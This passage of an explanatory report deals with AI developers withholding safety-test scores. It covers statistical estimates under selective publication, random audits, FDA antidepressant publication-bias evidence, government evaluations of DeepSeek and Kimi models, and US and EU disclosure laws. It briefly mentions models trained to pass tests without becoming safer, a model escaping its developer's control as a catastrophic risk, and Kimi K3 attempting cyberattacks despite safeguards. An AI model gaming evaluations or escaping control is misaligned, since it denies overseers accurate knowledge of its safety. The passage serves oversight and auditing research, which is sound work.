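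The estimate is not enough to certify that a model is safe. Suppose a regulator wants to be 90% sure that a model scores at least 60. If we ignore selection, the model in the example has a 94% chance of scoring that high, so it passes. But if the developer had a 95% chance of running the test and would hide only scores below 60, the probability falls to 44%. The comparison data are the same in both cases, so the regulator cannot use them to choose between the two figures.

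The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* makes a similar distinction. It calls for developers to use information about other models when they design their tests. It also allows them to treat a new model as similarly safe to an older one, partly because its benchmark scores are no higher, but they must have run those benchmarks, so a predicted score would not count.

The estimate also doesn't justify accusing a developer of hiding a bad result. Even if there is a 0.95 probability that the developer ran the test, the chance of a hidden bad score is only 53%, and that figure assumes the developer follows the 60-point rule.

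Relying on predictions causes similar problems in medicine. Bujkiewicz and colleagues warn that overoptimistic predictions of treatment effects can lead researchers to run trials that are too small, or can make a treatment look like better value than it is.

### Warning signs

Some features of the data should make an analyst widen the interval or decline to give an estimate:

- There are few comparable models. With only ten, a correlation estimated at 0.4 has a 95% interval from about −0.31 to 0.82. The prediction interval in the example would extend about 29 points on either side instead of 22, even before allowing for selection.
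- The developer used a new training method. The new model may then not belong to the same group as the old ones, and the relation between capability and safety may have changed.
- All the reference scores are self-reported. The average is then probably too high and the spread too small.
- The estimated correlation is close to 1. With a correlation of exactly 1, the prediction in the example would be 88 with a standard deviation of zero. This is much more likely to reflect a small sample than a perfect relation between capability and safety.

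A new training method is the hardest of these to deal with. More outside tests of older models can improve the estimates of the average and the correlation, but they cannot show whether the new model follows the same pattern.

### Wording for the estimate

The wording should give the target, the main estimate, the assumption about missing results, and at least one estimate under a less favourable assumption. For a real model, it should also name the test and its version, state how many comparable models outsiders have tested, and give the evidence for the probability that the developer ran the test. For the invented example, it could read:

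> The developer has not published a score for this safety test. If the score is missing for reasons unrelated to its value, the public version would probably score about 77 out of 100 (95% interval 56 to 99), based on outside tests of comparable models. If the developer publishes only scores of 60 or more, and there was a 95% chance that it ran the test, the estimate falls to 66, with a 56% chance that the score is below 60. If the developer follows that rule and certainly ran the test, the score is below 60, probably around 55. The available data do not show which of these assumptions is correct. These figures are predictions and are not evidence that the model is safe to release.

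## Replacing the estimate with a result

The estimates for the invented model ranged from 55 to 77 because the analyst did not know which results developers withhold. A few of the missing scores, drawn at random, could narrow that range, but more published scores would not.

### Why a few random results are worth more than many chosen ones

Suppose 1,000 models' scores on the safety test average 70, with a standard deviation of 12, and developers publish only scores of 60 or more. About 800 scores become public, and they average 74.2. An analyst who treated them as a random sample would calculate a standard error of 0.3 points, although the average is 4.2 points too high.

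The expected squared error of an average based on $n$ scores is

$$\text{bias}^2 + \frac{\text{variance}}{n}$$

Publishing more scores under the same rule reduces only the second term, so the typical error never falls below 4.2 points. The average of $n$ scores drawn at random from all 1,000 models is unbiased and has a typical error of $12/\sqrt{n}$. Eight random scores therefore give about as accurate an estimate of the overall average as 800 scores published under the rule.

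An auditor can get an even more precise estimate by keeping the published scores and sampling only from the unpublished ones. The 200 unpublished scores average 53.3, with a standard deviation of 5.6. A random sample of ten would estimate that average with a standard error of 1.8 points. The average for all models is then 0.8 × 74.2 + 0.2 × 53.3 = 70.0, with a standard error of about 0.4. The best guess for a model whose score is still missing falls from 74 to 53, and the analyst doesn't have to assume a rule for which scores developers withhold.

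A random audit also tests the predictions. In the earlier example, developers withhold any result more than 8 points below its prediction, and the predictions overestimate the missing scores by 14.5 points on average. Hiding published scores and predicting them did not reveal this error, but auditing five of the missing scores would, with a standard error of only 1.6 points.

The auditor has to draw the scores by lot and run any test that the developer skipped. If developers can decline, those with the worst models may do so, and the original problem returns. The six heart-failure results that Bai and colleagues recovered had this weakness, because trialists chose whether to reply. Other kinds of new data settle less:

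| New data | What they settle |
|---|---|
| More scores that developers choose to publish | Nothing about selection, though averages and correlations become more precise |
| Outsiders' repeats of published scores | Whether the published scores are accurate |
| A list of the tests each developer ran | Whether a missing score exists |
| All results from a tester that chose its tests in advance | The missing scores of the models it tested |
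| Missing scores drawn at random | How missing scores differ from published ones |

### What the drug regulator's files revealed

Medical researchers can compare published results with a nearly complete set held by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). To get a drug approved in the United States, a company must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the FDA, including those it never publishes. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Turner and colleagues, compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles.

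The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 appeared in articles that the researchers thought made them look positive. A doctor who had read every published article would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA considered only 51% positive.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in an update with the same main title, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Effects are in standard deviations:

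| | 12 older drugs | Four newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect according to the FDA's files | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect according to the journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Exaggeration in the journals | 32% | 21% |

Reporting improved, but more than half of the newer negative trials were still unpublished or misleadingly presented. The drop in exaggeration is less certain. When Turner and colleagues counted only the doses the FDA had clearly approved, the exaggeration for the newer drugs disappeared, partly because those doses tend to be the ones that worked.

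Several reforms came between the two groups of drugs. The public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, but few companies used it at first. In 2004 leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and registrations then rose by 73% in five months of 2005. A 2007 law required many trials to be registered and called for a public database of basic results.

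The 2022 study lists a registry number for 22 of the 30 newer trials, and journals published results from all 22. Of the eight without a number, six never appeared in a journal, and all six were negative. Registration may have led to more publication, but the unregistered trials could also be older, or companies could have registered the trials they meant to publish.

Registration did not stop companies from presenting results misleadingly. Two of the registered trials, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, found no significant benefit. They were published only in an article that pooled them, departed from the planned method of handling dropouts, and reported a significant benefit. Using the planned method, Turner and colleagues calculated a pooled effect of 0.10 (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.28).

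Enforcement has also been weak. Turner and colleagues report that the government had left uncollected more than $5 billion in fines under the 2007 law, and that many journals still published unregistered trials. They could not separate the effect of the reforms from that of lawsuits and bad publicity.

The FDA's files are more reliable because the agency receives each protocol before the trial begins, so a company cannot later hide the trial or change its main outcome. The equivalent for AI would be to require developers to file a list of planned tests before they know the results, and then to report the result of every test.

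### What independent testers publish

CAISI came close to this in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, where it committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results" (CAISI, 2026). V4 looked about as capable as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were two months old, on the tests DeepSeek chose, but it was closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old, on CAISI's tests.

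The difference came from particular tests. V4 scored one point below Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, but 14 to 17 points below it on three tests that DeepSeek had not reported, which covered hacking, programming and abstract reasoning. Even the hacking result was partly an estimate, because CAISI ran V4 on only some of the tasks and used a statistical model to fill in the rest.

Choosing tests in advance keeps testers from selecting them by result, but testers still choose which models to evaluate. All the evaluations of named models that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has listed since 2025 are of Chinese models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, with American models included mainly for comparison. CAISI's assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 also covered jailbreaks and agent hijacking, so outsiders now have better official safety data on some Chinese models than on their American rivals.

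The supply of such reports has become less certain. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a reported order in June to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre, since renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. That claim seems too broad, since NIST lists several later items, including one on a Chinese model released in August.

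One of those later reports, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers ran only some of their hacking tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, a reason unrelated to its scores. But the text gives the American results only as a group average, which cannot be used to fill in a missing score for any one model. The testers had also switched off the American models' safeguards, so those results do not describe the public versions.

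AISI and METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, have each published reports on American models such as OpenAI's o1. Staufer and colleagues graded six of their reports from 2024 and early 2025, and none included information on how the evaluators were selected or paid. Readers could not easily judge whether the developer had influenced the contents.

METR also runs its time-horizon test on many models, and Epoch AI does the same with GPQA-Diamond and other benchmarks. Giving every model the same test leaves little room to choose tests by their results. But these tests measure capabilities, and missing capability scores are already the easiest to predict.

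### What the law requires developers to disclose

New legal duties in Europe and the United States cover some of the results that developers used to publish or withhold as they liked.

| Rules | What developers disclose | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, for developers that sign it | Evaluation results on four major risks | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, at release | The public, with redactions |
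| The same two state laws | Summaries of assessments of risks from internal use | The state government |

A California State Assembly analysis calls SB 53 "very light-touch". Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that developers' public reports must also cover third-party evaluations. New York's duties are nearly the same, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, but they don't start until January 1, 2027.

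The New York amendments, in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), leave developers much of the choice over what to test. Developers must summarise the assessments they carried out under their own safety framework, but the act does not list any tests. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as help with weapons or a model escaping its developer's control, that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a developer could comply without publishing anything about bias or sycophancy.

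Developers may redact their reports to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but where possible they must describe what they removed and why. From a note that a hacking result was removed, an analyst could learn that the result exists and the stated reason it is missing. Large developers that break their own frameworks also face penalties under the act of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. If a developer has promised a particular test in its framework, it has therefore very probably run it.

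Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a review of 13 organisations, concludes that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly direct information "behind closed doors". The EU rules and the states' treatment of internal use fit this pattern, but the public summaries in California and New York are an exception.

### Whether a reporting rule could be an instrument

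An instrument has to change what developers report without changing their scores. The New York act contains three possible instruments, but all have problems.

**The size threshold.** Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish results. Richer developers can afford better models and more safety work, so a fair comparison would use developers just above and just below the threshold, but there are too few of these. Suppose a law made developers above the threshold publish every score on a safety test, while those below it published only scores of 60 or more. If their models were equally safe, the published scores might average 70 above the threshold and 74.2 below it. With five models on each side, the standard error of the difference would be 6.7 points. An 80% chance of detecting the 4.2-point difference would take about 100 models on each side.

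The act applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. More computing power usually makes a model more capable, so this threshold is related to the scores. Developers can also plan their training to stay just below it.

Models released just before and just after the starting date of January 1, 2027 should be similar, but what large developers publish may hardly change then, because California already requires much the same reports.

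Requiring developers to publish every result on a fixed list of tests would do more than any of these. A regulator could also create a good instrument by lottery, drawing five tests from a list of 50 for each new model and requiring the developer to publish those results. Chance alone would decide which scores became public, so the lottery would also be a random audit. New York's act allows the office that administers it to consider further reporting or publication requirements, which might include a lottery like this.

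### Training for the test and keeping results secret

One objection to required tests is that developers will train their models to pass them. Scores could then rise without the models becoming safer in other situations. This would also bias the comparison at the revenue threshold. Suppose training for the test raised the average score of developers above the threshold from 70 to 75. The smaller developers' published average would still be 74.2, and an analyst would wrongly conclude that the smaller developers were hiding nothing.

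Drawing the tests after training ends makes this harder, because a developer would have to prepare for all 50. Another defence is to keep the questions secret. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reports that a new NIST programme will grade models on exclusive data. CAISI's programming test for DeepSeek V4 was also private. V4 did poorly on that test, but also on the hacking test, which CAISI built from challenges on an existing platform. Training for public tests may therefore explain only part of V4's better results elsewhere.

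Security is also a reason to keep some results confidential. The Kimi K3 report says the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks, and that it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts. Such details warn defenders but could also help a criminal choose a model.

A regulator that receives all the confidential results could publish only the average difference between withheld and published scores, without identifying any model. Analysts could then use that figure instead of an assumption about selection. From 2028, New York's office must send the governor and legislative leaders an annual report that includes anonymised data on safety incidents and any other information it considers relevant to the safety of these models. The average might fit there, but the act does not require the office to publish the report, and the public summaries and confidential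 reports available to the office may not contain comparable scores.

This arrangement depends on the regulator publishing the average whatever it is. ABC News reports that CAISSI's staff were recently asked to report informally to the White House, and that critics fear officials could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. The rules for government testing are also hard to check. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration declined to release key documents about its voluntary testing scheme, despite an agreement with a nonprofit that had sued for them. If officials choose which results to release based on what they show, the published scores will again be a biased sample.
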